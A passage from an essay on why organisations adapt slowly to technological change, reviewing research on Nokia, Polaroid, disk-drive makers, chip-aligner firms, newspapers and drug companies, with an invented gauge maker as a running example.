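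The researchers expect the pattern to be weaker where a false report has immediate consequences, as on a flight deck, though a hazard can stay hidden for years, as it did at NASA. They also think an organisation can regulate its top managers' emotions. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes how other groups at Nokia helped its leaders contain their first reactions to strategic options as the company moved from phones to networks.

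### Judging a warning after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after an event, to see it as more predictable than it was. A researcher looking through the gauge company's files finds the saleswoman's note about electronic sensors. The same folder holds three predictions that proved false: that plants would switch to plastic gauges, that they would rent gauges instead of buying them, and that a foreign rival would halve its prices. Someone who knows what happened may pick out the first note and describe directors who ignored a clear warning, but the directors had all four warnings. The same caution applies to the early warnings at OpenAI in 2026.

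Informants also know how events turned out. A Nokia middle manager may find it more comfortable to remember being afraid than being wrong about the iPhone, and a top manager may prefer to think that his staff misled him. Vuori and Huy tried to limit this by separately asking people at different levels about the same events, and by asking about particular occasions instead of general impressions. They also showed their explanation to 23 informants, 21 of whom agreed with it, and sent a summary to 331 former Nokia managers. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. These responses show that people who were there recognise the account, but the account also gives many of them an excuse. The admissions of doctored charts and hidden delays seem more trustworthy because they make the speakers look bad.

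Documents written before the outcome are better evidence than the interviews. Confidential papers confirm that Nokia's top managers gave touch screens a high priority. Two employees' private notes from 2005 to 2007 mention fear among colleagues, and a consultant's report from 2007 identifies a lack of courage as a problem. A Finnish newspaper reported the same year that fear was driving Nokia's staff to join unions, although they were afraid of losing their jobs or being exploited. People were evidently afraid while Nokia still led the market, but the claim that fear led them to mislead their superiors depends much more on the interviews.

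Tripsas and Gavetti published their article the year before Polaroid's bankruptcy and described the shift to digital imaging as still under way. Knowledge of the bankruptcy could not have shaped their account, though they could already see that the digital business was doing badly. *Polaroid into digital*, a study of the company and snapshot photography, examines a sheet that Polaroid gave its shareholders in 1991. The sheet shows a Polaroid camera, a Polaroid print, a scanner, a computer and a laser printer. Polaroid correctly predicted in it that businesses would convert their images into digital files, but the digital file still starts as a Polaroid print. That fits the account of managers who could imagine digital technology but not the end of film, although a company writing to its shareholders would probably have shown its main product anyway.

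Researchers also have many explanations to choose from once they know that a firm has failed. Perini, Carneiro and Miller (2024) observe that explanations of strategic inertia span different levels of analysis and are not integrated into a common theory. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, notes that earlier accounts of Kodak tended to settle on inertia as the explanation. A fairer test would be to collect every warning a company received in a given year, including the false ones, and compare its responses. If the gauge company's directors looked into plastic gauges, rentals and the foreign rival but dismissed the sensors at once, their belief about recalibration was probably to blame. If they left all four notes unread, a different belief about profit would have made no difference.

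## Why money and staff stay with the existing business

Suppose the gauge company's directors read the saleswoman's note and accept that sensors could make money. They have already paid for the research, but to sell sensors the company also needs a production line, a sales team and some of its best engineers. It can get these only by taking them from work that its gauge customers are waiting for.

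### Eight sensible refusals

The numbers in this example are invented. In the year after the laboratory's demonstration, the budget committee has 10 million dollars for new products, enough for five projects at 2 million each. Managers propose one sensor and five improvements to gauges. Existing customers have asked for the gauge improvements, and the committee expects each to bring in 3 million dollars. Early sensors drift in the heat of a chemical plant, so the first buyers would be small breweries, and the committee expects only 1 million from them. It funds the five gauge projects, since replacing one with the sensor would reduce the income it expects by 2 million dollars.

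The committee sees a similar list every year and refuses to fund the sensor eight times, which saves 16 million dollars. By the ninth year, sensors work well in chemical plants and gauge profits begin to disappear. If eight years of steady work on sensors would have let the company keep 10 million dollars of profit a year for the following ten years, it has given up 100 million to save 16 million. Later money is worth less than money now, but even with both sums discounted at 10% a year, the company has lost about 29 million and saved about 11 million.

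It is hard to identify a single meeting at which the committee made the wrong decision. One year's funding would not have produced a competitive sensor, so a committee that expected later committees to refuse funding was right to refuse it too. The company could have obtained the larger sum only by committing for eight years, and nobody put that choice on the agenda.

The committee also didn't know that sensors would win. On the discounted figures, the eight-year programme is worth its cost only if the chance of sensors winning is above about 37%. Directors who honestly put that chance at 25% would have been right to refuse the programme every time, even though the company could still have lost the market.

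In practice the committee may never see the sensor proposal. A product manager hears a dozen ideas a year from her engineers and has time to prepare a proper case for three. Her promotion depends partly on how many of her proposals succeed, so she stops putting the sensor forward after one refusal. The directors would like a sensor, but because none is on their list of proposals, they conclude that nobody has a good plan for one.

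An approved project can also lose its staff to the existing business. Suppose a gauge manufacturer is developing a sensor for breweries, and a refinery that buys a tenth of its gauges reports a fault. A manager borrows two sensor engineers for a month, but they stay until the autumn. The breweries don't complain about the delay because they aren't customers yet.

Clark Gilbert, who studied newspapers facing the internet, used the term "resource rigidity" for this failure to change where money and staff go. At Intel, however, ranking projects by margin steered factory capacity towards the newer product, so the practice doesn't always protect the old business.

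### Disk drives, from 14 inches to 2.5

In the best-known account of this problem, Joseph Bower and Clayton Christensen (1995) of Harvard Business School start from the questions a careful manager asks before investing: do our customers want this, how big will the market be, and will it make a profit? The better managers are at asking and answering these questions, the more closely their spending follows the needs of existing customers.

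Their evidence came from makers of hard disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning disks. The industry names each generation of drive after the diameter of its disks. According to Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, mainframe computers used 14-inch drives and minicomputers used 8-inch ones. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s, while notebooks used 2.5-inch drives.

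Large, diversified companies such as IBM and Control Data dominated the disk drive industry in its early years. Christensen recounts in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) how newcomers established themselves in new segments of the market and then took the older ones. Of the 17 firms that made drives in 1976, only IBM's operation was still running under the same ownership in 1995. However, 109 of the 129 firms that entered over those years failed. Rodime, a Scottish company, was the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983, but in 1991 it announced that it would file for bankruptcy.

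Igami pooled data from the four changes in drive size and found that only about half of the incumbents ever made the next size. Those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, attribute the delay to how customers' demands shape the way firms allocate resources. A project gains support inside a firm when a powerful customer wants the result. The established firms' customers had little use for the early small disk drives, which were simpler and at first suited only emerging markets. Christensen and Bower describe how projects that had no customers yet languished for lack of support and money.

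The small drives could later invade the main market because technical progress can outpace what buyers need. In another invented example, buyers of desktop computers need 40 megabytes of storage, and their needs grow by 20% a year. A small drive holds 20 megabytes, and its capacity grows by 40% a year. It meets their needs when 20 × 1.4^t = 40 × 1.2^t, after about four and a half years. A larger drive that started at 80 megabytes and improved just as fast would still hold four times as much, but buyers would no longer need the extra space and could choose the small drive for its size or price. An incumbent that waited for those buyers to ask for the small drive would start about four and a half years after its rivals.

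### What "disruptive" means

Christensen called the small drives disruptive, using the word more narrowly than most people do now. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways that existing customers already value, such as by adding storage. A disruptive innovation is worse by that standard at first, but simpler, cheaper or more convenient. It starts among the least demanding customers or in a new market, and improves until mainstream customers will accept it.

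Michael Raynor, who wrote a second book on the theory with Christensen, adds in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that a disruptive product can open a new market without being cheap or low in quality. The first mobile phones cost much more than landlines, but they worked in places where people had been unable to make a call.

The term therefore refers to a product's route into the market, not to how advanced its technology is. A change can make an incumbent's skills obsolete without being disruptive in this sense, if it serves the best customers from the start. People still disagree about the definition. Christensen et al. (2018) complained that the theory's core concepts were widely misunderstood, and Konno (2026) proposes another definition after examining 149 documents.

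### Lepore and the choice of cases

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked the theory in the New Yorker in 2014. In a passage quoted by e-Literate, she described Christensen's first book, *The Innovator's Dilemma*, as "a set of handpicked case studies". She also disputed his account of those cases. One of her examples, cited by Slate (2014), was Seagate, a drive maker that Christensen had presented as a typical victim but that was still among the industry's leaders.

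She also criticised Christensen's test of success. He counted a drive maker as successful if its revenue reached 50 million dollars, at 1987 prices, in any year from 1977 to 1989, so a firm could pass in 1986 and go bankrupt in 1988.

Raynor replied that every definition of business success is arbitrary, and that Lepore had not shown that a different threshold would change the findings. He also answered her point that US Steel, another supposed victim of disruption, was still the largest steel producer in the United States. In 1966 US Steel had revenue of 4.4 billion dollars and Nucor, its disruptive rival, had 21 million. By 2012 each had a little over 19 billion. A company's survival can evidently hide a very large decline relative to a rival, so Raynor's argument about steel is stronger than Lepore's.

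His defence also narrows the theory. He says in *Of waves and ripples* that disruption can succeed without bankrupting incumbents, and that the theory explains how newcomers succeed, not why established firms fail. Yet he and Christensen wrote in their 2003 book that disruptors were on a path that would "ultimately crush the incumbents".

### Asking experts about all 77 cases

Lepore reinterpreted a handful of cases. King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, went through all 77 that they found in the two books, and surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each. To avoid prompting them, the researchers didn't mention disruption until the end of the conversation. They asked about four elements of the theory:

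| Element | Cases that fitted, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were capable of responding to the newcomer | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven cases, or 9%, fitted all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, four or five cases would probably fit them all by chance, so the elements hardly seem to occur together as the theory implies.

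The second element, that established organisations exceed their customers' needs, had the least support. One expert, asked whether surgery had done so before less invasive methods arrived, asked in return whether that would mean the risk of death had been too low. The third element, that established organisations are able to respond, also failed often. The researchers who developed the theory had suggested that national postal services could have defended themselves by offering email, but an expert doubted that their executives had enough control over prices and labour to try. American law schools could not move freely into online teaching because their accrediting body limited it.

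Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) remarks that the study takes a "very literal view" of the theory. This criticism is partly fair, since one person's opinion can decide how a case is judged, and a product may overshoot the needs of its least demanding customers while others still want more. But the 77 cases were the theory's own examples, and 60 of them did not meet its overshoot condition, which is too many for a few eccentric answers to explain. In responses published in 2016, Vázquez Sampere and Bienenstock rejected the study's conclusions, and Zuckerman asked whether supporters and critics were both stressing the wrong parts of the theory.

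Overshoot helps to explain how an inferior product could win over mainstream customers, but it matters less to the argument about budgets, which depends only on incumbents having been able to respond and not doing so. The experts thought incumbents had the ability to respond in 47 cases, and many of the experts described managers who had overlooked or misjudged a threat. The big meatpackers Swift and Armour, for instance, dismissed boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. That sounds more like a misread warning than a budgeting problem, though, and the survey did not ask how each firm had divided its money.

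The budgeting mechanism can explain how capable firms go wrong, but it is not a reliable way to predict that they will. The most direct support for it comes from the disk-drive research. Even there, an expert on disk drives told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate had overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and lost its lead for a time, but that Seagate and its rivals usually responded well.

Christensen and Bower made a forecast that failed. They warned that drive makers were neglecting a new 1.8-inch format just as earlier firms had neglected earlier formats. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in public, and they told him he was making the mistake they had described. By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives. A budget committee that had learned to fund every small, unprofitable novelty would have wasted money on that one.

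### When the new product replaces the firm's own sales

An incumbent may also hold back because it has correctly calculated that it would gain less from the new product than a start-up would. Suppose the profit is 100 dollars on a sensor and 80 on a gauge. A start-up that sells a sensor gains 100 dollars, but the gauge company gains only 20 if the customer would otherwise have bought one of its gauges. This is cannibalisation, in which a firm's new sales replace its own old ones.

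The calculation changes if the customer is about to buy the start-up's sensor, because the company will then lose the gauge profit anyway and gains the full 100 dollars by making the sale itself. Incumbents also have a reason to move early, which economists call preemption. Each firm that adopts a technology leaves less profit for later ones, which may deter them from entering. Because preemption encourages early adoption and cannibalisation discourages it, theory alone can't settle whether an incumbent should be slow.

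Igami (2017) measured these forces in the disk-drive industry from 1981 to 1998. In the 2013 working version, he concentrates on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, because both competed for the same desktop computers. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers substituted one drive for the other. He then inferred production costs, and from those the profit a firm would make with any given number of rivals. Finally, he estimated the one-off costs of adopting the new drive that best explained why each firm adopted it, waited or left the industry when it did.

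With the model built, he could remove one force at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each incumbent in two, so that one half went on making old drives and the other could make new ones without caring about the first half's sales. He measured the gap as the difference between the shares of newcomers and incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period. The 2013 version gives these results:

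| Simulated industry | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.32 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.27 |
| No preemption | 16.45 |
| Same adoption cost for incumbents and newcomers | 51.73 |

Removing cannibalisation closed about half the gap in that version. Igami's published estimate is that cannibalisation explains at least 57%. Incumbents were slow even though adopting the new drive cost them less than it cost newcomers and they had strong reasons to get in first.

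Incumbents that waited too long also had less to gain from adopting. In the 2013 model, an incumbent's chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37% as 1988 approached and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drive, and another could expect little profit. A newcomer may be able to exploit an incumbent's hesitation. In the *Disruptive Timing* model, an entrant can delay or prevent an incumbent's response by choosing when to enter.

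Igami suggests that cannibalisation could explain much of what researchers had called organisational inertia. This is probably the finding in the disk-drive research that most weakens the case for blaming culture, since firms with no cultural problem would have lagged too. The remaining 43% or less of the lag doesn't measure the effect of culture either, because it could have other causes.

Igami's method, however, assumes that firms foresaw demand and production costs perfectly, so it cannot show a manager misjudging the market. The estimated cost of adoption also combines everything that slowed or helped a firm, including its culture. That cost was 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for newcomers in the model's units, but newcomers could recover 4.00 by selling up, which leaves 0.60. Igami accepts that newcomers may therefore have been better at the innovation itself, while incumbents saved on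 the cost of entering the industry. The estimate also comes from a change in which old and new drives had the same buyers. When 8-inch drives appeared, they went into minicomputers rather than mainframes, so early sales would have replaced fewer of an incumbent's own. Christensen and Bower's explanation may matter more in that case.

A real company can try something like Igami's split by giving the new product to a separate unit. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* mentions units told to develop products that will cannibalise the company's current sales, and notes that some managers will see this as a threat to their own interests. At the gauge company, shareholders gain 20 dollars when a sensor replaces a gauge, but the results that decide the gauge division head's bonus fall by 80 dollars. If she sits on the budget committee, the company may hold back the sensor even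 when its owners would profit from it.

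## Why routines outlast the decision to change

In the ninth year, with gauge profits falling, the company's directors finally fund the sensor. They build a production line, hire programmers and move their best engineers across. Three years later they have a sensor that few customers want. Each new version waits fourteen months for the quality board, the sales staff present it once a year with the gauge catalogue, and the service department books annual recalibration visits that the sensor doesn't need. The directors have redirected the money, but the staff still work as they did for gauges. Clark Gilbert called this second failure routine rigidity.

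### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

A company can fail in this way even when it has nearly every skill the new product needs. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains this by distinguishing knowledge of how each part of a product works (component knowledge) from knowledge of how the parts fit together and affect one another (architectural knowledge). An architectural innovation keeps the basic idea behind each part but changes the links between the parts.

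Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. If customers switched to central air conditioning, the company would need compressors and refrigerants, and everyone would see at once that they had a lot to learn. A portable fan is harder to recognise as a challenge. It has a blade, a motor, a guard, controls and a housing, just like the ceiling fan, so the engineers may believe they already understand it.

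A fan's five parts form ten pairs, and companies don't regularly discuss every pair. Once an industry settles on a standard design, its engineers learn which pairs matter. Control designers find they need to know the motor's power but not its materials, so they stop asking about them. Someone who wants a quieter fan first looks at how the motor sits in the housing, because that worked last time. These habits save a lot of effort, and after a while nobody needs to remember the reasons for them. In a portable fan, however, the weight of the housing starts to affect how well the blade can work. If the blade and housing groups have never had a reason to meet, they may not find this out until a prototype falls over.

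In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker designed an engine hood in a new steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers discovered that they didn't quite know why their usual methods had always produced good hoods in ordinary steel.

### Chip-making machines and their makers

Henderson and Clark examined the idea in the market for photolithographic aligners, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. They collected data on research costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed over a hundred people. The machines changed design four times, and each time a different firm came to dominate sales of the new type.

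| Type of aligner | How it prints the pattern | Firm with the largest share of sales to 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% |
| Proximity | A small gap separates mask and wafer | Canon, 67% |
| Scanner | Reflective optics scan the mask's image onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area of the wafer after another | GCA, 55% |
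| Second-generation stepper | Larger lenses, with a fresh alignment at each site | Nikon, 70% |

In nearly every case the leaders invested heavily in the technology that came next, with poor results. Canon took 21% of scanner sales, Perkin-Elmer took 10% of sales of the first steppers, and GCA took 12% of sales of second-generation steppers, which were still new in 1986.

Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, shows how this could happen. Contact between mask and wafer can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer, so that year Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also hold the two slightly apart. This change required more precision from the mechanism that sets the gap, though it looked small. In a contact aligner, the mechanism only has to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, because touching keeps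 them parallel afterwards. When the machine is used as a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height, and exactly parallel to the wafer, while the light is on. Its ability to do so depends both on its own design and on how the designers have connected it to the rest of the machine.

Kasper treated the new machine as a routine extension of its product line and only slightly modified the old mechanism. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onwards had the proximity setting, but customers rarely used it. When they complained about misaligned patterns, Kasper mostly blamed errors in processing the wafers, which it believed had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. Then Canon released a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper judged it by the standards they used for their own machines and called it "merely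 a copy". Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981.

At Nokia, people softened bad news for their superiors because they were afraid. Henderson and Clark don't suggest that anyone at Kasper was afraid to speak. Kasper's engineers had seen both the complaints and Canon's machine, but they misread them by applying rules that had worked well in the past.

GCA is a closer example of a company that decides to change but can't carry out the decision. It too first called Nikon's machine a copy, but it later fully recognised the threat and tried to build a competing stepper. Its engineers worked in groups organised by component, and communication between departments followed the design of the old machine. They could improve each part to its limits, but Nikon's advantage came largely from how the optical system worked with the rest of the aligner, and few people at GCA had the job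 of understanding that.

Architectural knowledge probably doesn't fully explain Kasper's decline. The company also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top managers several times in the late 1970s. Market leadership had also shifted before the new designs arrived. Kulicke and Soffa, which sold the first successful aligner in 1965, had lost its lead to Cobilt and Kasper by 1974, apparently while contact machines were still the standard. The interviews took place in 1987 and 1988, when the outcome was already known, so hindsight may have influenced them, although the researchers did send their histories back to participants for correction. The engineering part of the account is the most convincing, because someone could work out that a proximity aligner needs a better gap mechanism without knowing which company won.

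All of this can happen in a culture that doesn't dislike new technology. Dorothy Leonard-Barton, who studied product development, argued that the skills, technical systems, management systems and values that give a firm its advantage can also hamper projects that need something different. She called these "core rigidities" (1992). The gauge company's pride in finished products is one such value. It helps the company make good gauges but slows software development, and the directors can't easily keep it for one and drop it for the other when the same people work on both.

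### Newspapers and the fear of the internet

In 1981 Barry Staw and two colleagues proposed that a sense of crisis often strengthens people's habits instead of breaking them. Under their threat-rigidity hypothesis, people and organisations that feel threatened take in less information, concentrate decisions in fewer hands and fall back on what they know best. This helps when the threat is familiar, as when a gauge bursts in the test bay and staff should follow the drill, but it does harm when the threat is new and the drill no longer applies.

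By contrast, prospect theory, from the psychology of decisions, predicts that people facing a loss tend to take bigger risks to avoid it, so frightened managers might spend boldly on something new.

Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers and online publishing suggested that a sense of threat can prompt a company to invest in a new technology without changing how it works. According to an earlier report of this research, summarised in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change* (Kaplan and Henderson, 2005), newspapers that saw the internet as a threat were more likely to invest in it than those that saw it as an opportunity. But the threatened newspapers then reproduced their printed product and its business model online, and missed many new kinds of revenue.

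Fear of losing revenue can push an organisation to fund a new technology quickly and also to run it by its old routines. For example, the publisher of a hypothetical newspaper fears losing the job advertisements that pay for the newsroom, so the board approves a website within a week. Because the matter is urgent, the board puts the print editor and the advertising director in charge of the site and asks for results by the end of the quarter. They copy the next day's pages onto it at midnight and sell the same advertisements in the same sizes. A junior employee suggests letting readers search for jobs by town and salary, but the advertising director puts this off until things calm down.

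The newspapers in Gilbert's research had some success only after they created separate organisations for the internet, run by managers who saw it as an opportunity. Fear could then motivate the parent companies to fund the work without also determining how the money was spent.

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate Gilbert's findings with long-run data on book retailing and telecommunications. According to ESCP's digest of their work, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, the data covered German booksellers and European mobile operators. In these cases, seeing a change as a threat was neither necessary nor sufficient for moving money towards it, whereas Gilbert had concluded that it was both.

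König and colleagues found that "threat" conflated whether managers expected a loss or a gain with how much control they felt they had. Managers who expected an imminent loss loosened spending only when they felt moderately in control, probably because people who feel helpless see no point in spending and people who feel fully in control see no hurry. A threat is therefore not sufficient to loosen spending, nor is it necessary, because managers who expected a gain also moved money, at least when they considered the change especially relevant and felt strongly that they could control it.

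Gilbert's threatened newspapers spent freely and kept to their old methods. In the revised theory, old routines can also survive when managers hold back money, which they may do if they expect a loss and feel little control. The shortage then makes the routines more rigid. At the gauge company, for instance, a sensor team that can't afford its own sales staff might have to borrow the gauge sales staff, who would bring the annual catalogue with them.

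Separate units seem to help in both studies. König and colleagues add that this is because people in such a unit develop their own identity and come to see the change as something they can gain from and control.

FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed, which seems right. The distinction between resource and routine rigidity held up, but Gilbert's simple rule about threats did not. The revised theory also comes from interpreting cases, and its several combinations of expectation and control can fit more patterns than Gilbert's rule could. Researchers still need to test it on firms that weren't used to develop it. Until then, a chief executive who wants a budget for sensors has some reason to warn the board about losses, but should be more careful about frightening the people who will have to invent the product.

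### Why a new bonus scheme may not help

The gauge company's directors might try to change the routines by offering a generous bonus for good work on the sensor, but no manager at the company has ever had to judge what good work on a sensor is.

Much of what a company rewards depends on this sort of judgement. An engineer who works weekends on a project usually has no contract promising her a reward. She does it because her managers have long noticed and rewarded such effort. Economists call this understanding a relational contract. No court would enforce it, but the employer keeps to it because its staff's trust is worth more in the long run than the money it could save by breaking its word.

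Kaplan and Henderson argue that incentives of this kind develop alongside a shared understanding of the work. Over many years, managers learn what helps the business and employees learn what managers reward, and each group shapes what the other learns. A routine therefore reflects what people have learned about both doing the job and getting ahead. Kaplan and Henderson suspect that learning whom to reward may be harder than learning the work itself, because results arrive late and are affected by luck.

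In one model from organisational economics, an employee's total reward is W = w₀ + bP, where w₀ is the fixed part, P is the useful output that managers see and b is the bonus for each unit of output. Output depends on how much effort she puts into two kinds of work, a₁ and a₂, so that P = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂. The weights p₁ and p₂ are the value of each kind of work to the firm. In practice, managers have only a rough idea of these weights, which they have picked up from experience with the old product. If everyone knew the weights, a change of technology would cause no trouble, because the firm would publish the new formula and people would adjust.

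Suppose an engineer divides her time between perfecting products before they ship and correcting them after customers report problems. In this invented example, an hour of perfecting gauges was worth 3 points to the company and an hour of correcting them 1 point. For sensors the values are reversed, but the managers don't know that and still use the gauge values. They credit her with 30 points for ten hours of perfecting a sensor, which is worth 10, and with 10 points for ten hours of corrections, which are worth 30. At 100 dollars a point, she earns 3,000 dollars for the less useful work and 1,000 for the more useful. Doubling the bonus widens the gap from 2,000 dollars to 4,000, which gives her a stronger incentive to do the less useful work.

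Counting something simple, such as lines of code or patents, would avoid the need for judgement, but staff could then raise the count without helping the company.

Even if the managers learn the right weights, she has to believe they will use them to set her pay. One day a sensor she shipped early will embarrass the company in front of an important customer, and she has no earlier cases to show whether her managers will stand by her. Her colleagues in the gauge division may also object. They spent years earning promotion through flawless work, and now they see someone get a bonus for correcting her own faults. They could reasonably feel that the company has broken its promise to them. Managers who foresee this may keep the old scheme for everybody. A new safety policy could fail to reach daily work for much the same reason.

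Moving the sensor team to another town would make the difference in pay less visible. Kaplan and Henderson point out that the move could also cut the team off from the knowledge and other assets that were the reason for keeping it inside the company.

Their argument is plausible but mainly theoretical. They draw on Kaplan's fieldwork at one firm and reinterpret other people's studies. For example, they read the disk-drive research as showing that incentives to serve big customers shaped what managers noticed. If beliefs and incentives always develop together, almost any failure will seem to fit the argument. A fairer test would offer the same bonus to two new units, only one of them led by people who had already built the new kind of product elsewhere. If the bonus worked only in that unit, the other probably lacked the ability to recognise good work. If it failed in both, the staff may not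 have trusted that it would be paid.

### Research that stops before development

Evidence from large drug companies covers a later stage, when a firm has paid for research and must decide what to do with the results. IESE Insight's *Unlocking innovation* describes Rahul Kapoor and Thomas Klueter's study of 50 pharmaceutical companies from 1989 to 2008. Kapoor and Klueter recorded whether each company's research on two new technologies, monoclonal antibodies and gene therapy, led to an attempt to develop a product.

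Antibody treatments and gene therapies both required knowledge that the companies lacked, but they differed in how they would earn money. Patients take antibody treatments over a long period, so the company is paid repeatedly, as it is for its older drugs. A gene therapy is typically given once, or much less often, and has to be tailored to the patient. Companies moved their own antibody research into development fairly readily, but were less likely to do so with their own gene-therapy research. One executive compared gene therapy to a square peg in a round hole, because managers struggled to make an economic case for something so unlike their existing products. Polaroid's managers had similar difficulty with a camera that used no film.

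The companies also obtained gene-therapy research from outside. Research that they paid outside laboratories to do stalled much as in-house research did, but research from alliances with start-ups or research organisations, or from start-ups they bought, moved into development more readily. In contract research the company's own managers still decided what to develop, whereas alliance partners had a say in the decision, and acquired start-ups tended to keep their leaders and some independence. This suggests that the way the companies chose projects for development was a bigger obstacle than their scientists' lack of skill.

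One weakness of the comparison is that companies did not choose their partners at random. A firm may buy a start-up because its therapy looks close to becoming a product, in which case some of the difference existed before the purchase. Gene therapy was also risky in those years, and a manager who turned down a project may have been right about its prospects even if he judged it by comparing it with a pill.

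## How long change takes, and whether sudden or gradual shifts are harder

Nine years after the gauge company's saleswoman first saw a rival's electronic sensor, the company still works much as it did then. It is structurally inert because it changes too slowly for its market.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman, the sociologists who defined structural inertia in this relative way in 1984, also explained why slow-changing organisations are so common. Customers and investors favour organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their spending and decisions. Refineries, for example, bought from the gauge company because every gauge had passed the same fourteen-month test. An organisation can be this consistent and accountable only if it works in much the same way from day to day, which it achieves through routines and through members who take its arrangements for granted. These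 routines and habits also make it hard to change. Because unreliable organisations fail more often, the survivors tend to be slow to change, even if nobody in them chose to be.

Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derived a formal version of the argument, in which the median level of inertia in a closed population of organisations rises over time. Selection favours inertia more strongly where an organisation's structure is intricate and where its members can't easily see how the parts affect one another. A technological discontinuity usually brings in newcomers, so the population is no longer closed. The argument can therefore explain why an industry consists mostly of slow-changing firms when a discontinuity arrives, but it gives no reason to expect those firms to survive it.

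### How far the technology moves during the lag

Before a warning changes daily work, somebody has to notice it, somebody has to interpret it, managers have to decide on a response, and staff have to implement it. Carter concentrates on interpreting and deciding, but an organisation can lose just as much time on noticing and implementing. If the four steps take n, i, d and m months, the adaptation lag is L = n + i + d + m. The gauge company's saleswoman saw the rival sensor in the third year and the directors funded their own in the ninth, so the company took six years to reach a decision. It has now been implementing that decision for three more.

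If a technology's relevant capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a lag of L months. With a lag of 18 months, capability grows by a factor of about 1.7 if it doubles every 24 months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every six. The organisation adapts equally quickly in both cases, but in the second its new practice suits a technology with an eighth of the current capability.

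Whether an organisation adapts in time also depends on how much growth its old practice can handle. If the capability doubles every T months and the practice works until the capability has grown by a factor of F, the organisation has T × log₂F months to adapt. It adapts in time if its lag, L, is no longer than that. Suppose the gauge company's staff check sensor alarms by hand and can manage until there are four times as many. Since log₂4 is 2, the company has 48 months if alarms double every 24 months, but only 12 if they double every six. With a lag of 18 months, it would adapt 30 months early in the first case and six months late in the second.

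Quicker decisions might not be enough to save the company. If noticing, interpreting and deciding take three months each and implementing takes nine, deciding immediately would only cut the lag from 18 months to 15. To adapt just in time, the company would have to complete each of the first three steps in one month, or implement faster.

The company falls even further behind if it stops tracking the technology while changing its own practices. Suppose it sets out to match today's capability, takes 18 months to do so, and only then checks the technology again. If capability doubles every six months, the technology will be 8 times ahead of the company's practice when the first round of changes takes effect, and 64 times ahead just before the second round takes effect 18 months later.

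The calculation suits technologies whose growth people describe by doubling times, such as AI, but it leaves out a good deal. Doubling a sensor's accuracy doesn't double the number of plants that buy it, and customers may take years to adopt something that already works. Growth may also slow down or stop. Directors who know the growth rate can prepare in advance for eight times as many alarms, and if their forecast is right, the lag may do no harm. The lag may also depend on the doubling time, since staff overwhelmed by alarms have less time to build a better system for handling them. In a market, a company may only need to adapt faster than its rivals, who have lags of their own, but adapting faster than rivals doesn't prevent a hazard such as a gauge bursting.

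### Why the last step resists haste

Directors can triple a budget in an afternoon, but not their staff's know-how. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare spending to the flow from a bathtub's tap, which can be changed at once, and know-how to the water in the tub, which rises slowly and leaks away as knowledge goes out of date. A company can buy some of what it lacks, such as machines, but it has to build firm-specific skills, dealers' loyalty and customers' trust through years of consistent behaviour.

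Hurrying this process often costs extra, an effect Dierickx and Cool call time compression diseconomies. They illustrate it with an American visitor who asks a British lord how to get such a fine lawn. The visitor can easily arrange the good soil, good seed and daily watering the lord recommends, but the lord says to keep it up for five centuries. They also observe that a firm usually gains more know-how from research spending at a given rate over a given period than from twice that rate for half as long.

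Building know-how faster can cost more, as an invented example shows. Suppose the know-how a company gains each year is the square root of its spending in millions of dollars. Spending 1 million a year for four years yields 4 units of know-how. Spending the same 4 million over two years yields only about 2.8 units. To gain 4 units in two years, the company would have to spend 4 million a year, which doubles the total cost to 8 million.

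Dierickx and Cool acknowledge that many kinds of accumulation don't work like this, and there is evidence that firms could often go faster at no extra cost. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated how cost varied with speed in 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. Going faster would have raised costs in only 12% of the projects. On average, a firm could have saved 6.3 million dollars on a project by finishing it a month sooner. Delays in oil and gas may leave expensive equipment idle, so the result may not apply to learning a new way of working. But it undermines the excuse that an organisation must already be changing as fast as it can afford to.

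### Worse before better

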